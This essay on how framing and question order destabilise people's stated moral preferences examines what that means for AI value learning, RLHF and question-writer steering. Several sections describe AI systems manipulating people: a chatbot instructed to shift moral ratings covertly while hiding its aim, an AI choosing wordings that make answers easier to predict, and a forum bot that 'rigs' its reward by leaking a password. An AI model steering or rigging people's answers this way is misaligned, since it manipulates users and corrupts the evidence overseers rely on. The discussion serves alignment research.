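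Sugden's alternative is to stop reconstructing preferences and give people more opportunities to choose for themselves. This is attractive when people are choosing between cake and fruit, but it doesn't help much with an epidemic, where one decision applies to all 600 people.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the basis for alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those systems negotiate the standards.

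If they are right, unstable answers to hypotheticals are less of a problem, because nobody is adding them up into a utility function. But people still have to word the standards. One group might propose that a medical system should never gamble with lives it can certainly save. Another might propose that it should never accept certain deaths while there is a chance of preventing them. Both sound reasonable, but they recommend opposite programs in the disease problem. The advantage of negotiation is that people who dislike one description can propose another, which they can't do when answering a questionnaire. Whether the resulting standards would depend less on wording is an empirical question.

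### Whether long reflection escapes the problem

Many philosophers would say that we shouldn't rely on quick answers at all. Months of thought might make answers more stable, although a forced delay of 15 seconds did not.

Months of reflection would probably reduce these effects more than seconds would. With more time, a person can come across both wordings of the disease problem, notice that they describe the same choice, look for a reason to treat them differently, and hear what other people think. After that, the version they saw first might no longer affect their answer. The forced delay gave people time to think about one question but did not show them the other wording.

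But a person can't consider everything at once, so reflection has to start somewhere. One person might begin with Push, adopt a rule against using people as a means, and then interpret Switch in light of that rule. Another might begin with Switch, decide that the number of lives matters most, and reluctantly accept the shove in Push. Both could reach reflective equilibrium and still disagree. The same person might even have reached either position, depending on which case they considered first.

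Suppose a person starts from one description of a hypothetical and considers the arguments about it in a particular order. If they would reach the same view from every reasonable description and order, that view has a strong claim to be their own. If their view would vary, whoever chooses the description and order still has some control over it. That control would be harder to notice than a framing effect in a short questionnaire, because the person would now have a coherent set of arguments for their conclusion.

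An AI that could predict the results of long reflection could check this by comparing the results from many different starting points. It would probably find that a person reaches the same view from each starting point on some questions, such as whether cruelty for fun is wrong, and different views on others. We have little evidence about how many questions would fall into each group. Philosophers with years of training still showed order effects, though most had not spent those years trying to settle their views about trolley problems. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who judged the same cases again became more consistent, but people can become more consistent without converging, since two people can resolve the same contradiction by giving up different answers.

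The ownership argument also applies to long reflection, where it makes Armstrong's worry about drift more precise. After long reflection, someone may approve of influences they would reject today, so it matters which version of the person the AI asks. An AI could ask people in advance what kinds of influence they would accept. A person might welcome a change of mind about the Neanderthals that came from learning how they think and what they can feel, but reject one that came from hearing the same argument every day for a year.

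## Rules for combining answers that conflict

The woman who prefers the sure option when she reads about lives saved, and the gamble when she reads about deaths, gives an AI two answers to the disease problem. The economic model in *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) can represent both, because it lets an option's utility depend on its frame. Someone can then choose differently under different frames and still maximise utility. But if health officials ask the AI which program the woman's values support, the AI needs a rule for combining her answers.

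### Armstrong's weighted sum

Armstrong calls this step synthesis. The AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. For example, a fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale, gives each one a weight and adds them up. If J₁, J₂ and so on are the person's separate judgments of options A and B, the net preference for A is

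w₁·J₁(A, B) + w₂·J₂(A, B) + …

Suppose we score the woman's preference for the sure option as +1 and her preference for the gamble as −1. If both answers have a weight of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the AI treats her as indifferent. If her answer about lives saved has a weight of 0.7 and her answer about deaths has 0.3, the sum is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of the sure option. Swapping those weights gives 0.4 in favour of the gamble, even though her answers haven't changed.

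Armstrong thinks contradictions will usually do little harm, because a weighted sum tends to produce compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The disease problem doesn't allow such a compromise, because the officials have to fund one program or the other.

The weights start from how strongly the person holds each preference. Armstrong would reduce them for extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, because people have no experience of these and their usual concepts may break down. Choosing how many people survive an epidemic is fairly extreme too, but the reduction would apply equally to both wordings. Halving 0.7 and 0.3 gives a net preference of 0.2 for the sure option, so her answers would count for less against her other values, but the sure option would still be preferred.

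Meta-preferences can change which answer wins by raising or lowering the weights of particular preferences. Suppose both answers start with a weight of 0.5, and the woman says she doesn't want to make decisions about lives while she is alarmed. If the AI thinks the word "die" alarmed her, it might cut the weight of the answer she gave to that wording to 0.2, which leaves a net preference of 0.3 for the sure option. But she might also say that she doesn't want comforting language to distract her from the people who die, which would be a reason to cut the other answer's weight instead. Armstrong gives meta-preferences weights of their own, so a vague one doesn't have to overrule a strong preference.

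He accepts that the synthesis can be done in many ways and hopes the differences won't matter much, as long as every version avoids disasters. That standard is modest, since a synthesis could meet it whichever program it favoured.

Current AI training also combines conflicting answers, usually without anyone deciding what the weights should be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of AI responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of people prefer A to B, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(p / (1 − p)). A reward model trained only on the "saved" answers from Tversky and Kahneman's original results would score the sure option 0.94 above the gamble. One trained only on the "die" answers would score it 1.27 below, and one trained on equal numbers of each would score it 0.12 below.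 The proportion of each wording in the data therefore acts as a weight. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to show how a reward model can learn a consistent shift in raters' judgments.

An AI could also weight answers by when the person gave them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) repeated the kidney experiments on a larger scale, with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

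Some training methods give recent choices more weight, while others treat changes as noise. Keswani and colleagues argue that the right method depends on why the person's choices changed. Some of their participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. Their earlier answers are probably better evidence of their values if they were getting tired, but their later answers are if they were working out what mattered to them. It's impossible to tell from the choices alone which happened, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

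### Ranking options only when the choices agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid weights altogether. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to whoever evaluates the outcome. Wording, defaults and anchors are examples. They then define a ranking, P*:

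x P* y if the person never chooses y in any relevant situation where both x and y are available.

In the disease problem, the woman chooses the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other. She chooses each program once, so neither ranks above the other.

Leaving the programs unranked is different from treating her as indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, saving 201 people for certain instead of 200 should make her prefer the sure option. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the programs stay unranked unless the extra survivor changes her answer to the question about deaths.

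The rule can still exclude bad options. If a third program saved nobody and she never chose it, both of the other programs would rank above it. The rule's strict rankings also never form a cycle, so nobody could exploit them with a trick like the one Lichtenstein and Slovic used on the student with the bets. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking that never overrules a person's choices is less decisive than theirs. To give a firmer answer about the disease problem, an AI therefore has to overrule one of the woman's choices.

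The larger the framing effect, the more often the rule gives no ranking. Suppose someone will pay up to $20 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $50 after seeing a high one. Under the rule, buying the keyboard for $15 is an improvement and buying it for $60 is not, but purchases at prices between $20 and $50 are unranked. If anchors had less effect on this person, that range would be narrower.

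Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard suspect situations, in which the person misunderstood the options, for example because of a failure of attention, memory or forecasting. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into traffic after looking the wrong way, which doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car.

To apply this to the disease problem, an AI could ask the woman how many people she thought would die under the sure option when she read that 200 would be saved. If she thought it might be fewer than 400, the AI could discard her choice of the sure option. Only her choice of the gamble would remain, so the gamble would rank higher. If she understood both descriptions, the AI would have no misunderstanding to justify discarding either choice.

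The analyst decides which situations are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to state these judgments openly and support them with evidence, such as tests of what the person knew. Where the evidence is thin but reasonable people agree, an analyst can call a situation provisionally suspect, and critics can check whether the conclusion changes when that situation is included again. This makes the decision easier to challenge, but the analyst still has a lot of power, because when two wordings conflict, discarding one decides which answer is kept.

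They are wary of the simpler method of following whichever choice the person makes most often. An analyst can always invent more variations of a situation, so a count of situations means little. A rare wording might also be the one that people understand best.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the job of spotting suspect answers to another AI. In their method, a language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced an answer. The reward model then uses

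β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where β controls how much the answer counts, θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For instance, if θ is 0.5 and k is 10, an answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The researchers trained a small language model on data in which three-quarters of the labels favoured a biased answer. With their method, the model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% when β was fixed and 42.4% for the original model. The benefit depended on how well the judge detected the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias it detected well, but by at most 1 point for the four types where its detection was close to chance.

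Each of these test questions had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, but the disease problem doesn't. A judge could say that the mention of rescue biased the woman towards the sure option, or that the mention of deaths biased her towards the gamble. Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret answers only where psychologists have long documented less rational choices. Framing effects are well documented too, but the evidence for them doesn't show which answer is distorted.

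### Estimating from people whose choice does not depend on the frame

Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires knowing what a person would choose under every wording, while most surveys show each person only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, offer a way to learn something about preferences from separate groups. They make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change which option a person really prefers.
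- Chance, or something equally unrelated to people's choices, determines which frame each person sees.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame pushes everyone in the same direction or has no effect on them.

If the word "saved" only ever pushes people towards the sure option, then half of the students in the disease problem follow the wording, 22% choose the sure option whichever wording they see, and 28% gamble whichever wording they see.

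| | Would choose the sure option under "die" | Would choose the gamble under "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose the sure option under "saved" | 22% | 50% |
| Would choose the gamble under "saved" | 0% | 28% |

Let Y(1) be the share who choose the sure option under "saved" and Y(0) the share who choose it under "die". Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer the sure option is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 44%

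So a small majority of them, 56%, favour the gamble. But with only about 150 students in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the other 44% runs from 34% to 54%, so the true majority could be on the other side.

The estimate also changes if the frame pushes some people in the opposite direction to most. If 10% of students would gamble under "saved" and take the sure option under "die", only 12% would always choose the sure option and 18% would always gamble. Of the students who choose consistently, 40% would then favour the sure option. In general, people who go against the frame pull the estimate towards 50%, so they can make a majority look smaller than it is but can't reverse it.

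The more serious limitation is that consistent choosers may not be typical. They make up only half of the students here, and the formula uses no information about what the other half, whose choices followed the wording, prefer. Depending on that half, between 22% and 72% of all the students could prefer the sure option. It would have a majority only if more than about 56% of that half preferred it.

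People may resist a frame because they have strong views, and those views may differ from other people's. Goldin and Reck found a difference like this in data on workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees whose choice depended on the default were more likely to prefer joining than those whose choice did not.

There are two ways to estimate what people prefer when their answers change with the wording. The first is to make a separate estimate for each group of similar people, such as those with the same age and education, and then weight the estimates by group size. This works only if consistent and inconsistent people within each group have the same preferences. The second is to vary something that makes people easier to sway but doesn't affect what they prefer, such as having to remember a ten-digit number. This distraction may leave preferences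 about pensions unchanged, but in a moral question it could change which considerations a person cares about. Neither method helps if the people who follow the wording have no consistent preference to find.

The method also works much better for groups than for individuals, because one person's answer doesn't show whether they are a consistent chooser. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, someone who chose the sure option after reading about lives saved has only a 31% chance (22 out of 72) of being one.

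AI researchers have begun to test raters' consistency directly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed a dataset in which the same people rated the harmfulness of similar prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, a person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

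The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An AI taught only by consistent raters would therefore learn a noticeably stricter standard of harm. Part of the difference could be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The evidence is also limited because there were only three pairs of equivalent prompts.

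Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating inconsistent answers differently depending on why they vary. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which suggests they had no real opinion about it. The researchers would exclude or discount such answers. A person's ratings of a neutral reply about a controversial celebrity, however, may vary because they see it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another, so those ratings still contain some information about their values. Whether filtering or reweighting answers in this way produces better reward models is still an open question.

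### Letting the person settle the conflict

An AI could instead show the woman both versions of the disease problem, explain that they describe the same programs, and ask which answer she wants to keep. Her choice would then resolve the conflict without an analyst's judgment or data about other people.

Some evidence suggests that people will do this. The economists Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people whether their choices should follow a particular principle of decision-making, and also had them choose between lotteries. According to *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023), when people learned that their choices had broken a principle they accepted, 47% changed the choice and 13% gave up the principle, which seems to leave about 40% who did neither. The disease problem may be harder to resolve, because the woman could want her answers to match and still not know which one to change.

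When the AI asks a respondent which answer to keep, the wording of that question may also influence her choice. The AI could ask which description makes it clearer whom she can help, or which is more honest about the losses. The first question seems to favour the description of lives saved, and the second the description of deaths. If the AI says "You chose the sure option. Do you want to change your answer?", she may keep that answer because it looks like the default. A new description could mention both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths, but one would have to come first, and the order could affect her answer.

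*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that how people resolve conflicts between their preferences often depends on their circumstances and on how the issue is framed. The wish to be consistent is a higher-order preference, and some people may care more about something else. Some also feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so an AI can't assume that they would endorse the calmer answer.

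If the woman keeps the sure option under one version of this question and the gamble under another, the AI could ask which version she trusts more, but her answer may also depend on how that question is worded. Bernheim and Rangel object more generally that a choice between two earlier choices is just another choice situation. Adding it to the data can't make their ranking more decisive unless the analyst also discards the losing choice, and the analyst then needs a reason to give the later choice more authority. Asking the person for that reason creates another choice, with no obvious place to stop.

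Armstrong avoids an endless series of questions by ranking meta-preferences so that each one applies only to those below it. Someone still has to choose the ranking, and no higher level can correct for a badly worded question at the top.

The AI could ask the woman in several ways which answer she wants to keep. If she always picks the same one, that is a good reason to use it, though no series of questions can cover every possible wording. If her choice keeps changing, the officials will have to decide on other grounds.

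## How a question-writer can steer the answers

A question-writer chooses the wording of each question, the order of the questions, the answer format and any numbers the respondent sees. They also choose which cases to ask about and when to stop. These last two choices can change what an AI learns even if everyone's answers are stable.

Suppose someone always approves of diverting the trolley (Switch) and always objects to shoving a person in front of it (Push). An AI that asks them about ten variants of Switch will conclude that they would sacrifice one life to save five, while an AI that asks about ten variants of Push will conclude that they never would. Every answer is sincere, and rewording the questions would not reveal the problem.

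A writer can also steer the result by stopping early. Suppose opinion is evenly split and the writer can ask up to 100 people. If they ask all 100, "yes" will finish at least ten answers ahead about 18% of the time. But "yes" will be ten ahead at some point about 32% of the time, so a writer who stops as soon as that happens has nearly twice the chance of reporting a ten-answer lead.

### The arithmetic of steering

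Collecting more answers reduces random error but not the effect of the wording, as with repeated ratings from one person. If opinion is evenly split and 10,000 people answer independently, the standard error of the share choosing one answer is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, but a wording that adds 10 points to that share will still add 10 points.

A question-writer can test many wordings and keep the best one, without knowing in advance which will work. Suppose they test 100 wordings, whose effects on the share saying yes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best wording would raise the share by about 12.5 points. A policy that 40% of people would support under an average wording would then get about 52.5%.

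This assumes that the writer knows every wording's effect exactly. If they have to estimate the effects from surveys, some wordings will look good by luck. With m for the expected best draw in standard deviations, σ for the spread of the true effects and s for the standard error of each estimate, the average gain is

m·σ² / √(σ² + s²)

If 100 people answer each version, s is about 5 points and the gain falls by about 30%.

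| Wordings tested | Average gain, effects known exactly | Average gain, 100 answers per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 11.5 points |

The calculation also assumes that the effects are independent and that the share saying yes is not close to 0% or 100%. Real wordings of one question tend to resemble each other, which would make the gains smaller. The 5-point figure is only an illustration. It is much too low for the disease problem, where two wordings differed by 50 points, and probably too high for questions on which nearly everyone agrees. But a writer can also vary other things, such as question order and answer format. Ten wordings, two orders and five answer formats make 100 versions.

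### Two orders, two principles

Suppose an AI wants a general rule about killing one person to save five, and asks people about Switch and Push. It treats an act as acceptable if the average rating is on the good side of the midpoint. With the averages from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, where ratings above 4 are on the bad side, the AI would reach these conclusions:

| Order | Switch | Push | Rule the AI would infer |
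|---|---|---|---|
| Switch first | 3.2, acceptable | 5.2, wrong | Killing one to save five is acceptable as a side effect but not as a means |
| Push first | 4.2, wrong | 5.5, wrong | Killing one to save five is wrong either way |

Later, the AI has to decide whether to redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. It will redirect the gas if its survey began with Switch, but let the five die if the survey began with Push.

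A more careful AI would notice that 4.2 is barely on the bad side. It might instead subtract one rating from the other to measure how much the distinction between means and side effects matters to people. The difference is 2.0 points when Switch comes first and 1.3 when Push does, so question order would still change the strength of the principle by about a third.

The philosophers in that study endorsed the principle itself about equally often in both orders. An AI could therefore infer different principles from groups that stated the same ones. Here it would have done better to also ask about the principle directly.

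### Steering without meaning to

Some steering is deliberate. A carmaker might want a survey to show that the public accepts the rules its driverless cars follow, and an AI might prefer one set of values because they are easier to satisfy.

Steering can also be an unintended by-product of optimising for something else. Suppose an AI's designers reward it for predicting people's answers and let it choose the wording. In the disease problem, an AI that always guesses the majority answer will be right 78% of the time if it asks about deaths, but only 72% if it asks about lives saved. It will settle on asking about deaths and learn that people prefer to gamble. Rewarding the AI for getting quick or confident answers could have similar effects.

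Other influence is accidental, like that of the extra words in Gaines's version of the disease problem.

A question-writer's motive doesn't change the answer the AI records, but it does affect whether errors cancel when many versions of a question are averaged. If 100 people each write their own version, and each version shifts the result by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average will typically be off by 5/√100 = 0.5 points. If one AI writes a single version for everyone, the result will typically be off by 5 points. Averaging doesn't remove deliberate steering, or an unintended bias that pushes every version the same way.

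### What an AI adds

A human pollster can test several wordings, but an AI can generate thousands and try each on a different group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much selecting among AI-generated messages increases persuasion. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. In some conversations, the system generated at least 12 replies at each turn. A separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one.

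Selecting among candidate replies added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of two open-source models, but only 0.6 points on average to that of commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. An AI choosing between survey wordings could face the same limit, but could reduce it by deliberately writing more varied questions.

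An AI can also tailor questions to each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring in persuasion by giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and political party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is reassuring, but the models had no record of which descriptions had swayed that person before. An AI that had asked someone hundreds of questions might have one, and there is little evidence about how much it would help.

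The third addition is adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning. The AI uses earlier answers to choose the next question, usually the one likely to be most informative. If earlier answers don't show whether someone cares more about a kidney patient's waiting time or years of life gained, the AI can ask about two patients who differ only in those respects. This usually takes far fewer questions than picking pairs at random.

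Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that active learning usually assumes preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of questions. They simulated people who broke this assumption by changing how they weighed the features of each case partway through a survey of up to 50 questions.

When the cases had five features, the better of two active-learning methods generally went back to outperforming random questioning after the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because they relied on earlier answers that no longer applied. The better method still worked well when people made random slips in their answers, but it mostly lost its advantage when the weights varied from one question to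 the next.

These simulations had no question-writer who wanted a particular result, but they show how an early answer can have lasting effects. If a frame changes the answer to question 3, it also changes which questions the AI asks next. Adaptive questioning also tends to favor close choices, because the AI can already predict the person's answers to easy ones. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments, people changed their answers most on close choices. The questions that tell an AI the most about someone may therefore be the ones whose answers are easiest to steer.

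### An experiment that changed only the question

Some researchers openly steer people's answers to make them easier for an AI to learn from. A reward model is built on an assumption about how people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, the model will infer the wrong preferences from their choices. The usual remedy is to improve the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's choices fit the assumption.

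The participants learned the scoring rules of a simple computer game about a delivery vehicle, then compared pairs of short routes. Under the "partial return" model of choice, people prefer the route that scores more points along the way. Under the "regret" model, they prefer the route that wastes fewer opportunities. In the researchers' lottery example, partial return reflects that winning is better than losing, while regret reflects that buying a ticket was a bad decision.

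Showing people each route's partial return or regret shifted their choices towards the corresponding model, in an experiment with 124 participants. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people in each group. The most relevant experiment changed nothing except the question. Three groups of nine people saw one of these versions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
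- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes made choices fit partial return slightly better, a statistically significant difference. The question about decision-making moved choices towards regret, but the shift was not statistically significant. In a version of the game involving chance, another question significantly shifted people towards a model the researchers had not been aiming for. With so few people, all of these estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a writer can change answers with a few words and still misjudge how they will change.

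Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their goals, not the goals themselves. They could check the result because they had set the game's scoring rules, and the answers to the reworded questions did help an AI learn to play the game well. Moral questions have no scoring rules to check answers against. If an AI asks which policy has "better outcomes" because its model can only represent outcomes, people who care about promises or rights will have to leave those concerns out, so their answers will fit the model better but represent their values less accurately.

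### Leading questions in conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that used conversation to steer people's moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

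The chatbot had instructions to lower any rating above 5 by mentioning considerations such as pressure on the person who did the act. If the rating was below 5, it brought up considerations such as foreseeable harm. It had to make these points through questions and comparisons, end each turn with a question and never reveal its aim.

| Conversation | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
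|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot encouraged strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed away from the end of the scale the person had started on. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway, so Teng and colleagues compared the results with ratings that had started on the same side before a neutral conversation. The chatbot still had an immediate effect. The evidence that this effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings that had started high also fell after neutral conversations, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed.

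The experiment didn't compare leading questions with a balanced discussion of each act, which might also have made people's ratings less extreme. It therefore shows that a chatbot can change moral ratings while asking leading questions, but not how much of the change happened because the questions were leading.

This experiment tested persuasion more than question wording, since five minutes of conversation can introduce many new considerations. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the steering. That may be right, but people can notice steering and still like whoever is doing it.

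### Moral advice

A direct recommendation can have a much larger effect. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment from May 2023 in which 1,269 people read a short piece of ChatGPT's advice before judging Push. Among those who knew the advice was ChatGPT's, 70% thought pushing was right after reading an argument in favour, compared with 27% after reading an argument against. When the advice gave only a recommendation, without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. Results were similar when the researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed moral advisor.

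No group judged Push without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how far each recommendation moved people's ratings. But question order hardly changes ratings of Push, so the large gap between groups given different advice shows that a judgment can resist one kind of influence and still be very open to another.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found smaller effects in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 when a stranger would pay $300. In their first study, 189 people marked their judgments on a 100-point scale between the selfish and altruistic options. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a philosopher.

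In another of their studies, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with other problems. The researchers had told the chatbot to give half of them useless advice, such as dealing with lazy colleagues through daily interpretive dance. People rated the bad chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later moral advice influenced them about as much as the good chatbot's did.

The last study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. A bare recommendation followed by a restatement of the dilemma moved answers 7 points toward the selfish option, and sensible reasons worked no better. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel unappreciated, moved answers 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The evidence is mixed, because *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*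 (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasons had about as much influence as human social pressure, while those without reasons had less.

These experiments tested advice rather than question wording, but wording may also work as advice. People may read "200 people will be saved" as a hint that the question-writer favours the sure option, which would make it a weak recommendation given without reasons. An AI's wording might influence people more if they already treat the AI as an adviser.

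### Persuasion at scale

The largest experiments are about political opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the most persuasive commercial model moved people's agreement by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI changed opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI gave. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages,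 it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

So these figures are a poor guide to what an AI could do with a short hypothetical. One or two sentences can't contain 37 claims. Armstrong's rule of counting only first reactions to short questions would exclude long conversations, but it would still allow a slanted description or a hint about which answer the AI prefers.

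AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again 5 to 10 months later. An AI that records someone's opinion straight after persuading them will store the full shift, and may still be acting on it when the person has mostly returned to their earlier view.

It is less clear when AI changes what people do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI that was trying to raise money increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But in Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, donations were no different after a discussion with an AI adviser, a discussion with another person or no advice at all. People still rated the AI as more convincing than the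 human advisers. One possible reason for the different results is that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was instructed to raise donations, while Maier and colleagues' AI was there to advise.

### When a model answers for people

Armstrong expects an AI to predict most answers instead of asking people, and it can't change people by talking to them when it only predicts what they would say. But the order and wording of questions also affect language models' answers.

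Some of these effects have no obvious human equivalent. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, a preference for options in a certain place in a list, from selection bias, a preference for labels such as "A" or "B". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about how well models agree with people on moral questions don't hold up. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse a model's decision.

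In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave four OpenAI models several versions of Switch and Push, 100 times each. The original version named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" (or the equivalent for Push) and requested a yes or no. The other versions changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often three of the models said yes.

| Model and case | Original | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Full description of the case | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
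|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Switch | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Switch | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini, Switch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, Push | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Push | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, Push | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |

GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 99% is a smaller shift in judgment than it looks. In the original version of Switch, 14% of its responses were yes, 17% were no, and the rest were refusals or unclear. Himmelreich thinks asking for advice triggered the model's safety training. The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But an AI that counted only clear answers would have learned that opinion on Switch was almost evenly divided in one version and unanimous in the other.

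The answers also changed over time. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original version of Switch in 30% of 1,000 attempts. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of 100 attempts, a drop far larger than random error would explain. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the safety filters around the model. Whoever maintains a model could therefore change the predicted values even if the questions and the people stayed the same.

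These are older models, and Himmelreich asked for their own answers rather than predictions of what people would say. A model that predicts people well might learn to reproduce human framing effects without adding its own. Designers would have to check this against people's real answers for each kind of question, because asking the model 10,000 times would only measure the model's tendencies more precisely.

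A question-writer who tests wordings on people simulated by a model can easily try a million versions, but the most effective one may work because of a quirk in the model, such as a preference for option "A". That wording might have little effect on real respondents. If an AI learns values only from the simulated answers, the quirk will still end up in those values.

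## Limiting the question-writer's influence

An AI that will later be rewarded for satisfying the values it learns from people has a motive to steer their answers. Armstrong gave this warning when he set out the synthesis in 2019, and added that designers can remove the motive. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics behind that claim.

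*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum. The bot earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. It can earn more by revealing the password while pretending to ask for it. A leading question in a survey similarly suggests an answer while appearing to ask for one.

### Rigging and influence

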